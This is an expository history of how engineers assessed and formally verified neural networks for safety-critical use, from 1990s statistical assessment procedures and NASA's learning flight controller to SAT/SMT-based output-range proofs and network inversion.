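# Early Safety Assessment and Verification of Neural Networks, from the 1990s to the First SAT-Based Proofs

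## Neural networks, safety requirements and SAT solvers

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input it could receive. Engineers began to want such proofs in the late 1980s, when they considered putting neural networks into aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant. A reviewer can read the instructions in a conventional control program and compare them with a specification, but can learn very little from reading a neural network, which consists mostly of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers tried several approaches to this problem over the next two decades, the last of which used SAT solvers, programs that work out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

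### The multi-layer perceptron

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the idea of a neural network in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt designed the first trainable one, the perceptron, in 1957. It had a single layer and could output only 0 or 1. Networks with more layers appeared by the 1980s, as Zhang and Li recount in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019).

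In a multi-layer perceptron, inputs pass through one or more layers of hidden neurons to an output, with no loops. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed response function. With n inputs, hidden neuron j first computes

y_j = a_j1·x_1 + a_j2·x_2 + … + a_jn·x_n + b_j

and a network with m hidden neurons and one output then computes

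ν(x) = c_1·σ(y_1) + c_2·σ(y_2) + … + c_m·σ(y_m) + d

The a's and c's are weights, and the b's and d are biases. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) used this form, with a single hidden layer, for the first SAT-based proof about a network.

In the 1990s, the response σ was usually the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(-r)). Its S-shaped graph rises from near 0 for large negative r to near 1 for large positive r, passing through 0.5 at r = 0, and its slope never exceeds 1/4. Later networks mostly use the ReLU, max(0, r), which consists of two straight pieces and is far easier for a solver to handle than an exponential.

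In principle, limiting a network to one hidden layer is not much of a restriction, because with enough hidden neurons it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Whether a proof is possible depends on when the network learns. If engineers train it during development and then freeze the weights, the same input always produces the same output, and they can analyse the network before installation. Zhang and Li contrast this with a network that keeps learning in operation, which needs checks while it runs. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used both kinds of training. The proofs described below concern frozen networks.

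### Training and generalisation error

Training starts from a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the network should produce. The standard algorithm, back-propagation, works in rounds. In each round, a forward step runs the examples through the network and measures the total error, then a backward step adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce it. Training stops after some number of rounds, for instance once the error has settled below a chosen threshold.

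A network can match its training examples closely and still be badly wrong between them, which practitioners call overfitting. So they estimate the generalisation error, the average error on inputs that were not in the training set. In the leave-one-out method, they train on all the examples but one, test on the missing one, and repeat until each example has been left out once. They usually summarise the resulting errors by their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error.

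That figure gives almost no information about the error on the worst input. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.01 on 9,999 inputs and by 1 on the ten-thousandth. Its root mean squared error is about 0.014, compared with 0.010 if it were also wrong by 0.01 on the last input. Even this small increase appears only if the tester happens to try the bad input. In a network with six inputs, a region that spans a tenth of each input's range fills only a millionth of the whole domain, and 10,000 random tests would miss it about 99 times in 100.

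Pulina and Tacchella trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict one coordinate of the tip of a PUMA 500 industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. Their 141 training examples came from a simulator, and in all of them the coordinate lay between -0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe for motion. The root mean square error in leave-one-out cross-validation was 0.024 metres, which they judged very satisfactory by the standards of the field, and the largest individual error was 0.123 metres. But their verifier found a set of joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres, well outside the safe range, while the simulator gave 0.17. This error of 0.314 metres was thirteen times the root mean square error.

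### The output-range requirement

Proving that a network is safe requires a definition of "safe". For ordinary software, the ideal is full correctness. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) cites Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computed the factorial function, which has an exact definition. There is no such definition of a picture of a cat. People train networks largely because they cannot write down the desired function, so they have no full definition to check the finished network against. However, they can often specify a limit that the output must never cross.

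The early proofs mostly concern a limit of this kind, the output-range requirement. Let I be the domain, which gives a lowest and a highest permitted value for each input, and let l and h be the lower and upper safety limits. The requirement is:

for every x in I, l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h

A network violates a safety requirement on its output if even one input produces a value outside the limits, however well it performs on other inputs. Quantities that need such limits, according to Pulina and Tacchella, include the reach of an industrial arm, the percentage of a component in a mixture and the dose of a drug.

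Keeping the output within a permitted range is a modest requirement. A network that returned the same harmless number for every input would satisfy it and be useless, and a drug dose can lie within the range and still be wrong for the patient. The proof also covers only inputs in the domain I, so the guarantee does not hold if a faulty sensor delivers a value outside it. Within that domain, though, the proof would rule out accidents caused by out-of-range outputs, which a low average error cannot do.

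### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input and two hidden neurons, and it will serve as the test case for each search and proof method:

ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), for x in [−2, 2]

In the notation above, both input weights are 1, the hidden biases are 1 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −1, and d is 0. The output must stay in [0, 0.65].

Calculus is enough to prove the requirement here. Since ν(−x) = ν(x), only x from 0 to 2 needs checking. The slope of ν at x is the slope of σ at x+1 minus the slope of σ at x−1. The logistic curve is steepest at 0 and flattens equally on both sides. For positive x, x+1 is further from 0 than x−1 is, so the slope of ν is negative and ν decreases from x = 0 to x = 2. Its highest value is ν(0) = σ(1) − σ(−1) ≈ 0.4621, and its lowest is ν(2) = σ(3) − σ(1) ≈ 0.2215. The requirement therefore holds, with the highest value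 roughly 0.19 below the upper limit.

This argument relies on a symmetry that a trained network would not have, and nobody can use it to find the maximum output of a network with six inputs and dozens of neurons. The important question is how each method could establish the limits of 0 and 0.65 without knowing the true range beforehand.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Suppose a tester runs the small network at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, sees no output above 0.4621 and declares it safe. The verdict is correct, but the method is not sound, because it would also pass a network whose output spiked to 3 at x = 0.5. Suppose instead that an analyst uses only the fact that each logistic response lies between 0 and 1 to show that ν(x) lies between −1 and 1. This method is sound because the bound holds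 for every input, and it would prove the network safe if the limits were −1 and 1. It is incomplete because the bound is too loose to give a verdict for the limits 0 and 0.65.

An "unsafe" verdict is easier to trust than a "safe" one if it comes with an offending input, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. Albarghouthi divides later techniques into complete verification, which turns the network into a system of constraints and solves it, and approximate verification, which runs whole sets of inputs through the network at once and accepts a less precise result.

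### How a SAT solver works

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. The formula normally consists of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here is one with three clauses:

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q or r)

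Setting q and r to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of p. Adding a fourth clause, (not q or not r), makes the formula unsatisfiable. The first two clauses together require q to be true, so the third requires r to be true and the fourth requires r to be false.

A formula with n variables has 2^n possible combinations of values, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 variables. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. A method that solved every formula quickly would therefore also give quick solutions to many other problems that seem intractable. Practical solvers are designed to be fast on the formulas that engineers produce, rather than on every possible formula.

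A solver begins by picking a variable and giving it a value, which is called a decision. It then propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last must be true, and that may settle other clauses. In the three-clause formula, suppose the solver sets q to false. The first clause then forces p to be true and the second forces p to be false, which is a conflict. Solvers based on work from the early 1960s would undo the latest decision, try the opposite value and, if that also failed, return to the previous decision.

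Marques Silva and Sakallah (1996), in *GRASP*, made the solver analyse each conflict before moving on. The solver traces the forced values backwards to find the assignments that caused the conflict, then adds a clause that forbids that combination. In the small example, the conflict arises because q is false, so the added clause is (q).

The worked example in the GRASP paper shows why analysing conflicts saves so much effort. The solver has made decisions at five levels and at the sixth sets x1 to true. Propagation then makes x2, x3, x4, x5 and x6 true one after another, which violates a clause that forbids x5 and x6 from both being true. Tracing back, the solver finds that x1 being true, with x9, x10 and x11 false, was enough to cause the conflict. It learns the clause (not x1 or x9 or x10 or x11), which immediately forces x1 to be false. This leads to a second conflict, which the solver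 traces to five variables that all received their values at level 3 or earlier, so the decisions at levels 4 and 5 had no bearing on it. GRASP therefore jumps straight back to level 3, whereas an older solver would have gone on trying alternatives at levels 4 and 5.

The gain was large, though not uniform. GRASP took 126 seconds to solve all 149 formulas in a test group drawn from the search for faults in a digital circuit. Two other programs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per formula, solved 53 and 64 of them. On a different group, of ten formulas, GRASP took 9,844 seconds, while one of those programs took 72. Marques Silva and Sakallah attributed such losses to the overhead of analysing conflicts. They also had to limit the length of the learned clauses that GRASP kept, because the store of these clauses grows exponentially in the worst case.

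Five years later Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues (2001), in *Chaff*, kept this kind of conflict analysis and concentrated on speed. On most problems a solver spent over 90 per cent of its time on propagation, much of it revisiting clauses needlessly. Chaff watches two alternatives in each clause and revisits the clause only when one of them becomes false. Its decision rule, which favours variables that occur often in recently learned clauses, also takes little computation. Chaff finished a set of 100 formulas from microprocessor verification in a total of 3,143 seconds, while GRASP and another solver, SATO, each failed to finish 19 of the first 20.

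In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte and colleagues (2023) attribute a breakthrough around 2000 mainly to two solvers, GRASP and Chaff. Other developers took time to catch up. At the 2002 SAT competition, only 4 of the 19 entrants learned clauses as GRASP and Chaff did, and many of the programs crashed. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but an "unsatisfiable" result, which matters most for safety work, had to be taken on trust until the early 2000s, when researchers began devising ways for solvers to output proofs that a separate program could check. The first such proofs were enormous, and compact formats came only in the 2010s.

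### Adding arithmetic

The variables of a network are real numbers, and a plain SAT solver has no arithmetic. An SMT solver supplies it by joining a SAT solver to a procedure for another theory, such as inequalities between real numbers. ("SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, illustrate the cooperation with this formula:

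not (a ≥ 3) and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)

The solver first replaces a ≥ 3 with p1 and a ≥ 5 with p2. The formula becomes (not p1) and (p1 or p2), which the SAT part satisfies by making p1 false and p2 true. The arithmetic part then finds that a would have to be both below 3 and at least 5, which is impossible. It returns a new clause, (p1 or not p2), which records that any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3. With that clause added, the SAT part finds no satisfying assignment, so the original formula is unsatisfiable. This exchange always ends, because a formula contains finitely many inequalities and these can yield only finitely many such clauses.

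To prove an output-range requirement, one gives the solver the requirement's negation. For the small network that is

−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and (ν(x) < 0 or ν(x) > 0.65)

A single query to the solver covers infinitely many inputs. If the solver finds a value of x, that input breaks the limits. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists and the network is safe.

The logistic function is an obstacle because it contains an exponential. The arithmetic procedures De Moura and Bjørner describe handle linear inequalities, but Pulina and Tacchella point out that theories with functions such as the exponential are undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every formula in them. Fränzle, Herde and colleagues made some progress in 2007 with *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*, which presented a solver that accepted such functions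 by combining SAT search with calculation on intervals. SMT solvers were coming into wider use at about the same time. Specialists had used them since the late 1970s, but De Moura and Bjørner wrote in 2011 that progress over the previous four years had opened them to a wide range of uses.

### When the methods arrived

SAT-based verification of neural networks arrived in 2010. The solvers had matured in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but the surviving formal analyses of networks from those years relied on linear programming or on bounds on how fast an output can change between two inputs. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), date the first attempts at rigorous verification to the early 2000s and call Pulina and Tacchella's paper seminal. Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of machine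 learning before them. Their claim holds for proofs by SAT solver but is too strong for proofs in general, because Zakrzewski had already proposed a deterministic check, with civil aviation in mind, in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001).

- Late 1980s onwards: network inversion, a search for an input that yields a chosen output.
- 1990s: assessment of a network through its development record and tests.
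- 1990s: output limits from intervals and linear programming.
- 2001: Zakrzewski's method, which bounds the output between test points.
- 2010: Pulina and Tacchella's verifier NeVer, the first to use a SAT-based solver.
- 2017 onwards: solvers designed for larger ReLU networks, after the discovery in 2013 of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misjudges them.

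## What safety engineers feared and how they assessed networks

In the mid-1990s Lloyd's Register, a classification society that had provided certification services since 1760, expected its clients to start building neural networks into safety-related systems. It had no method for assessing the networks, so it commissioned a three-year project from the Neural Computing Research Group at Aston University in Birmingham. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis from the project's first year, explained that networks offered a new market, and that whoever could assess them first would have an advantage over competitors. But if a certified system failed badly in conditions that the certificate covered, Lloyd's Register would lose credibility and might be liable.

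### Why networks were hard to assess

The project's standard example was a computer model of a marine engine. A conventional programmer derives equations from the physics of the engine and codes them, in principle without ever needing an engine, whereas a neural network developer trains a network to reproduce measurements from a running one. The network therefore has no rigorous specification, which Paven gave as one reason why the company's usual methods no longer covered every aspect of safety. Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997) reported the project's first results in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*. They also pointed to a related difficulty: developers put off setting an accuracy target because nobody knows before training how accurate a network will be.

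Analysts could not use a network's weights in place of the missing specification. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) describes how the weights complicate hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm. In function failure analysis, one common technique, the analyst works out what would happen if each function of a system did not run or gave a wrong result. A typical network has no separate functions, because its behaviour depends on all the weights at once, and the analyst cannot link any single weight to a particular hazard.

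Training replaces programming, so faulty data can do as much damage as a faulty instruction. Nabney and colleagues wanted good-quality data that represented the problem, but knew of few objective tests for either property. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997), the thesis from the project's second year, describes the possible problems: too few examples, too few in one class, uneven coverage, missing values, and more noise than the developers assumed. Some data sets also contain several correct outputs for the same input. If half the examples for an input have the output 0 and half have 1, the answer with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is incorrect.

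Engineers also worried about extrapolation, because networks are usually much less accurate away from their training data. The textbook definition of extrapolation, predicting outside the region that contains the training examples, is difficult to apply when there is more than one input variable. Nabney and colleagues used the density of the data instead. If an engine is measured only at idle and full load, half load lies between the measurements, but the network's output there is unreliable because it had almost no data nearby to learn from. The engine may also wear, so that old data no longer describe it well.

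A network that keeps learning after installation can forget what it learned earlier, because training on new examples changes the same weights that produced correct answers to the old ones. A response that engineers have tested and approved may then go wrong without anyone noticing. Kurd and Kelly associated this problem particularly with back-propagation.

In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, published Lisboa's review *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly cited it as an extensive survey of many areas of use. In their own view, networks had improved performance in fields including medicine, industrial process control and defence, but without giving enough assurance of safety. They wrote that industry had confined networks to advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for giving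 them larger ones.

### The story of the tanks

People who warned about unrepresentative data in the 1990s often told a story about the US Army. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network also correctly sorted photographs from the same two sets that had not been used in training, but it failed completely on new pictures that the researchers took in the same woods. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

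This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay that collects the known versions, traced none of them to a report of the experiment. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was the clouds, the time of day or the way a laboratory had developed the film. Lecture slides from 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, list as apocrypha a variant in which the network had to tell tanks from trucks and learned about parking lots. Doubts are almost as old as the published story. In 1994 Fernando Pereira asked in the online digest RISKS whether it had really happened or was just folklore.

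The tank legend most likely began with a question from an audience. In an email reproduced in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on training a network to find tanks in a picture. Fredkin had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. The email does not mention anyone testing the idea. The essay on the legend tentatively connects the talk with work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Kanal and Randall filtered absolute brightness out of their aerial photographs, so their system was unlikely to make the supposed mistake. Kanal later wrote that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports.

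The danger this legend describes is real, even if the events never happened. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of photographs and ran it on another. Its score fell from 57 to 36 per cent. For an assessor, the most instructive detail of the legend is the successful test on unseen photographs. These were taken on the same two days as the training photographs, and a held-out test cannot expose a bias that runs through the whole data set.

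### The Aston and Lloyd's Register procedure

The Aston group wrote its guidelines for people who already assessed conventional software. The guidelines covered multi-layer perceptrons and radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each hidden neuron responds according to the distance between the input and a stored centre. The group estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control used these networks for the kinds of problem the guidelines addressed. It postponed guidance on networks that acted as controllers themselves.

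An assessor had to establish both that the developers had worked in a controlled and planned way and that the finished network had passed its tests and met its specification. Nabney and colleagues considered neither sufficient alone. They set out the development in six phases:

1. The developers define the problem and decide how to measure success.
2. They collect data, along with what specialists already know, such as how smoothly the output should vary.
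3. They look for missing and corrupt values, plot the data, and turn raw measurements into more useful inputs.
4. They train a range of models, including simple ones to serve as benchmarks.
5. They connect the chosen network to the rest of the software.
6. They keep checking the network in operation and retrain it when necessary.

The order is not strict, since developers often go back for more data after a poor result in training. Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40 per cent of the development time.

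Nabney and colleagues treated the training data as part of the program, so developers had to keep the data under the same control as other project documents. Developers also had to record the random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and how the data are split into training and test sets. Without the seeds, nobody can repeat a training run and get the same network.

The ordinary software around the network is easier to assess. Nabney and colleagues compared the program that trains a network to a compiler, and the trained weights to the machine code that a compiler produces from a programmer's text. The training program is small and entirely conventional, so an assessor can examine it with existing methods. The assessor still has to test the network to find out whether the weights are any good.

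Training can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. The guidelines therefore called for several training runs from different random starting points. The developers then measured performance on independent data. They also had to test their assumptions, especially about noise. Minimising squared error, the usual way to train a network, suits measurements whose random errors follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with the same spread everywhere. If an engine's sensors are much noisier at high speed, training gives those readings too much influence, and a single estimate of the noise will be too small at those speeds.

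### Error bars and novel inputs

A held-out test measures average performance, but an operator needs to know how far to trust the output for each new input. The procedure used error bars and novelty detection to assess this.

An error bar is a range of likely values around a prediction. The principle is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose an engineer fits a line to five measurements at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of a new measurement around the line's prediction is then

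0.1 · √(1 + 1/5 + x²/10)

The 1 under the root comes from noise in the new measurement, and the other terms come from uncertainty about the line. At x = 0 the result is 0.11. At x = 10, far from the data, it is 0.33, because lines that fit the five points about equally well are farther apart there.

Bayesian error bars extend this idea to a network. The calculation considers many possible settings of the weights, gives more influence to those that fit the training data better, and measures how widely the resulting outputs differ. Where examples are plentiful, the plausible settings produce nearly the same output, so the bar is narrow. The calculation still depends on the chosen model. In the straight-line example, if the true relationship starts to curve at x = 5, the real value at x = 10 may lie far outside the error bar.

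Novelty detection uses only the input. The developers estimate how densely the training examples cover each part of the input space, and the system flags any input from a sparsely covered part. Fischer compared several ways to estimate this density. A single Gaussian curve takes little computation but may have quite the wrong shape. A histogram assumes no shape, but with several inputs most of its cells will be empty. Fischer concentrated on mixture models, which add up a moderate number of simple curves.

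Nabney and colleagues concluded that a system in safety-critical use should monitor its inputs for novelty and identify outputs likely to be unreliable. This monitoring would also show whether the engine or patient had changed since training. It would not catch a bad output for a familiar-looking input, such as one caused by overfitting between neighbouring training examples.

### The sleep monitor

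Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real applications, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. One was Questar, a sleep monitor that Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments and that clinicians were already using as a diagnostic aid. Specialists used to spend about an hour charting each night's sleep by hand, in 30-second steps, from an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Questar used RBF networks to sort the recording into three classes and converted the result into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1 for every second. It processed a night in ten seconds.

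The assessors praised much of the work. The developers had compared Questar with hand-made charts on 7,200 test samples and tried it under clinical conditions. Its results agreed with a hand analysis as closely as a second expert's did. The developers had also searched systematically for the best network size, used 30 years of clinical experience to choose the inputs, and kept scripts that made every experiment repeatable.

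However, the developers had set their performance targets only at the end of the project, and had not asked clinicians how much harm each kind of misclassification would do. Nobody had analysed how a different type of EEG recorder would affect the results. The developers had calculated error bars, but these were unreliable on new data, where a user would most need them. The network also tended to classify novel data as wakefulness, and the working system had no monitor to detect such data.

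A clinician could therefore see an ordinary-looking score for a recording unlike anything in the training set. Nabney and colleagues did not explain the bias towards wakefulness, but RBF networks with bell-shaped responses can easily produce such a fixed answer. When an input is far from all the stored centres, every hidden neuron's response is close to zero, so the output is nearly constant.

### The engine controller

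The other application was at an early stage. Aston was working with a manufacturer of engine management systems, which set the ignition timing and the amount of fuel by looking up values in tables. Engineers filled these tables through long experiments on real engines, adjusting the settings until each engine ran well at a steady speed and load. A table typically divided each input into 16 bands, and many of its cells had no measurement. The controller filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between measured values, which produced abrupt changes in slope. The project aimed to replace this interpolation with a network. (Engineers later argued that a trained network is as certifiable as a look-up table.)

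The assessors found that the work on error bars was particularly thorough and that the project followed the guidelines well for such a young project. But the developers had not ranked their objectives. Engine settings trade performance against emissions, economy and driveability, and the ranking strongly influences which error training should minimise. Much of the early data analysis existed only in notebooks. The developers had also assumed Gaussian noise of constant spread without checking this or finding out how much the network depended on it.

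Nabney and colleagues concluded that a carefully developed and tested network could be verified about as effectively as conventional software, and that a formal proof of correctness was generally impractical for either. Two case studies are weak support for that conclusion. Aston was developing the engine controller, and neither study followed an application through a long period of use to see whether the assessors had missed anything. The studies do show that outsiders with a checklist could find specific, correctable faults in work by two of the leading groups in the country.

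### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, started from the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 required such an argument for safety-related software in defence equipment, and called for it to draw on analysis as well as tests. Kurd and Kelly set out the top level of an argument for neural networks in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how smaller claims support a larger one. Their main claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting, and four criteria support it.

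Under G2, the network must compute the function its designers want. It may compute only part of that function, provided the designers have identified and dealt with the hazards for that part. Kurd and Kelly wanted evidence from inside the network that explained what its neurons and weights do. Rule extraction was one candidate method for producing it. They did not think it was enough to vary the inputs and watch the outputs. G2 is hard to meet because the specification of the desired function is missing.

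G3 requires the network's observable behaviour to be predictable and repeatable. A network may change its weights as it learns, but a correct response must not become a wrong one. One could argue that a network meets G3 by showing that learning stays within constraints derived from a hazard analysis. The simpler solution is to freeze the weights after development, but the network then loses the ability to adapt that made it attractive.

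G4 concerns faulty inputs, which Kurd and Kelly defined as inputs outside the specified set. The network must either detect and suppress these inputs or remain in a safe state despite them. One way to do this is with a "gating" network, which accepts data only from a validated region of the input space. The Aston group's novelty detector would serve the same purpose. Questar had no such monitor and would have needed one to meet G4. Kurd and Kelly made this criterion optional because its importance depends on the application.

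G5 requires that the network not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of its inputs. It comes closest to the output-range requirement. Kurd and Kelly suggested a monitor or a fixed bound on the output, but a bound can leave a serious error in place. Capping the robot-arm predictions at 0.35 metres would have brought Pulina and Tacchella's bad prediction into the safe range but left it 0.18 metres from the simulator's value.

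### Tests of performance as evidence of safety

Kurd and Kelly objected that most earlier work improved networks' performance and then presented the improvement as an argument for safety. One example was using several networks, each developed differently for the same task. Together they made fewer errors on a test set, but nobody could determine what function any of them computed. Kurd and Kelly made the same complaint about error bars, citing the Aston project, because the bars may help with uncertain outputs but leave the network a black box. They also criticised development procedures that relied on black-box testing and made no provision for hazard analysis.

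The Aston group had taken almost the opposite position. Nabney and colleagues held that any assessment of a network must be statistical, because people cannot interpret its weights as they can source code. They thought this might even be an advantage, since safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure and a network treated as a statistical model produces probabilities.

The lower the failure probability has to be, the more tests it takes to demonstrate it. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. If Questar had classified all 7,200 of its test samples correctly, and the samples had been independent, the result would have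 shown with the same confidence that its failure rate was below about 1 in 2,400. That rate might be acceptable for a diagnostic aid whose output a clinician checks.

The same method is impractical for an aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. Showing by tests alone that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of operation, and the test conditions would have to match those of real flights. Kurd and Kelly were right to demand analysis as well as tests for such systems. Their criteria state what a safety case would have to establish, but they did not supply the analysis and left the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

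### Networks that kept learning in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help a pilot keep control of an aircraft after damage, such as a stuck rudder or a missing surface, by learning how the damaged aircraft responded. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) distinguished the network trained before flight from the one that learned during it. For the pre-trained network, they listed specific checks: that loading it into the aircraft had not altered its weights, and that its outputs stayed in valid ranges and did not jump unexpectedly between training points. Networks that learned in flight needed further research, and the paper gave no comprehensive guidance for them.

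Part of the difficulty came from DO-178B, the standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied to airborne software, which required a program to behave in service as it had in testing. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues observed in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a learning program is still deterministic, since it does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. They saw the real problem as proving that learning would reach a good answer quickly enough and without becoming unstable.

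Speed and stability pull against each other. A learning controller repeatedly corrects its stored parameters by a rule of roughly this form:

new value = old value + K · (measured response − predicted response)

K sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In the simplest case, the controller estimates one parameter, T, whose true value is 1, and the difference between the measured and predicted responses is 1 − T. Each correction then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − K. The error takes 44 corrections to shrink to a hundredth of its size with K = 0.1, but only seven with K = 0.5. With K = 2.5, every correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large as the one before, so the estimate swings more and more widely. Real controllers have dozens of parameters, and a damaged aircraft may leave only a few seconds for learning. Jacklin and colleagues knew of no general method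 that could guarantee an answer in a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft.

Engineers also could not count on in-flight learning to reach the right answer. Like ordinary training, it can settle in a local minimum, and which one depends on its starting point. Engineers cannot fix that point in advance, because a pilot may switch the system on, or a computer may restart, at any moment. Good control can also interrupt learning. Once the aircraft flies smoothly, the commands hardly change, so sensor noise dominates the data and the estimated parameters drift towards zero. Adding small disturbances to the commands keeps the learning going, but such fixes are also difficult to verify.

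The weights that a network would have in an emergency depended on the flight up to then, so no test on the ground could reproduce them. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues therefore made monitoring during operation central to their assessment of the F-15 controller. Their confidence tool calculated Bayesian error bars for the network's correction signal while the network was learning. They tried it in a simulated flight at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound, during which the canards, the small control surfaces in front of the wings, failed. The error bars were narrow before the failure, widened sharply when it occurred and the pilot moved the controls, then narrowed again as the network adapted.

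The designers wanted this behaviour, but the width of the error bars reflects how settled the network's estimate is under the model's assumptions. A network can settle on a poor answer, and Questar had already shown that error bars can fail on new data. Gupta and colleagues separately examined the aircraft's response to a series of simulated canard faults. The network noticeably reduced the initial pitching disturbance for faults at one end of the range and had almost no effect at the other.

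The aircraft also had safeguards that did not depend on the network being right. In a NASA presentation, Bosworth described a learning algorithm that ran on its own processor and had limited authority over the aircraft. The main control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels and a higher software classification, and a limiter restricted the signals that the learning algorithm could send to them. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records that, with these safeguards in place, NASA let the network learn in real flight in 2006 while engineers introduced failures through the flight control system.

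### Aviation guidance in 2026

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178, still assumes that developers can trace a program back to its requirements. Levy and Perl report that EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, has set up a working group in coordination with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to find a way to verify and certify neural networks. They propose a statistical method for AI systems in general. An authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and a tool called RoMA would then test the network on random variations of given inputs. RoMA checks whether the network's scores for wrong answers follow a Gaussian distribution, transforms them if they do not, and calculates the probability of a failure from the fitted curve, which avoids the need for billions of tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the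 Gaussian assumption does not hold in every application.

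## Searching for inputs that make a network fail

Random tests find bad inputs only by chance. A tester who knows a network's weights can search for one deliberately by calculating which small change to an input would push the output towards a dangerous value, making that change and repeating. This procedure, called network inversion, dates from the 1980s. Its inventors mostly wanted to understand networks or train them better, but it also became an early tool for testing their reliability.

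### How network inversion works

Training adjusts the weights to fit fixed inputs. Inversion freezes the weights and adjusts the input. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that back-propagation could do this with almost no modification. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target output t and a starting input x.
2. Run the network forwards and compute the error E = ½·(ν(x) − t)².
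3. Carry the error backwards through the network to the inputs. This gives the gradient, the rate at which E changes with each input.
4. Move each input a little in the direction that reduces E.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the output is close enough to t.

The update in step 4 is

x_i ← x_i − η · ∂E/∂x_i

where η is the step size. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is

∂E/∂x_i = (ν(x) − t) · [c_1·σ′(y_1)·a_1i + … + c_m·σ′(y_m)·a_mi]

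Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and each term in the square brackets measures how strongly input i affects the output through one hidden neuron.

Williams demonstrated the method on a simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turned written words into speech sounds. Run backwards, the network produced spellings from sounds. It received the sounds one at a time and revised its estimate of the spelling after each one.

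Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann, at the German research centre GMD, discovered the method independently. Their 1989 paper, *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed it for any multilayer network with continuous responses. The paper outlined uses in constraint satisfaction (finding inputs that meet stated conditions), detecting the features a network relies on, and testing the network's reliability and performance.

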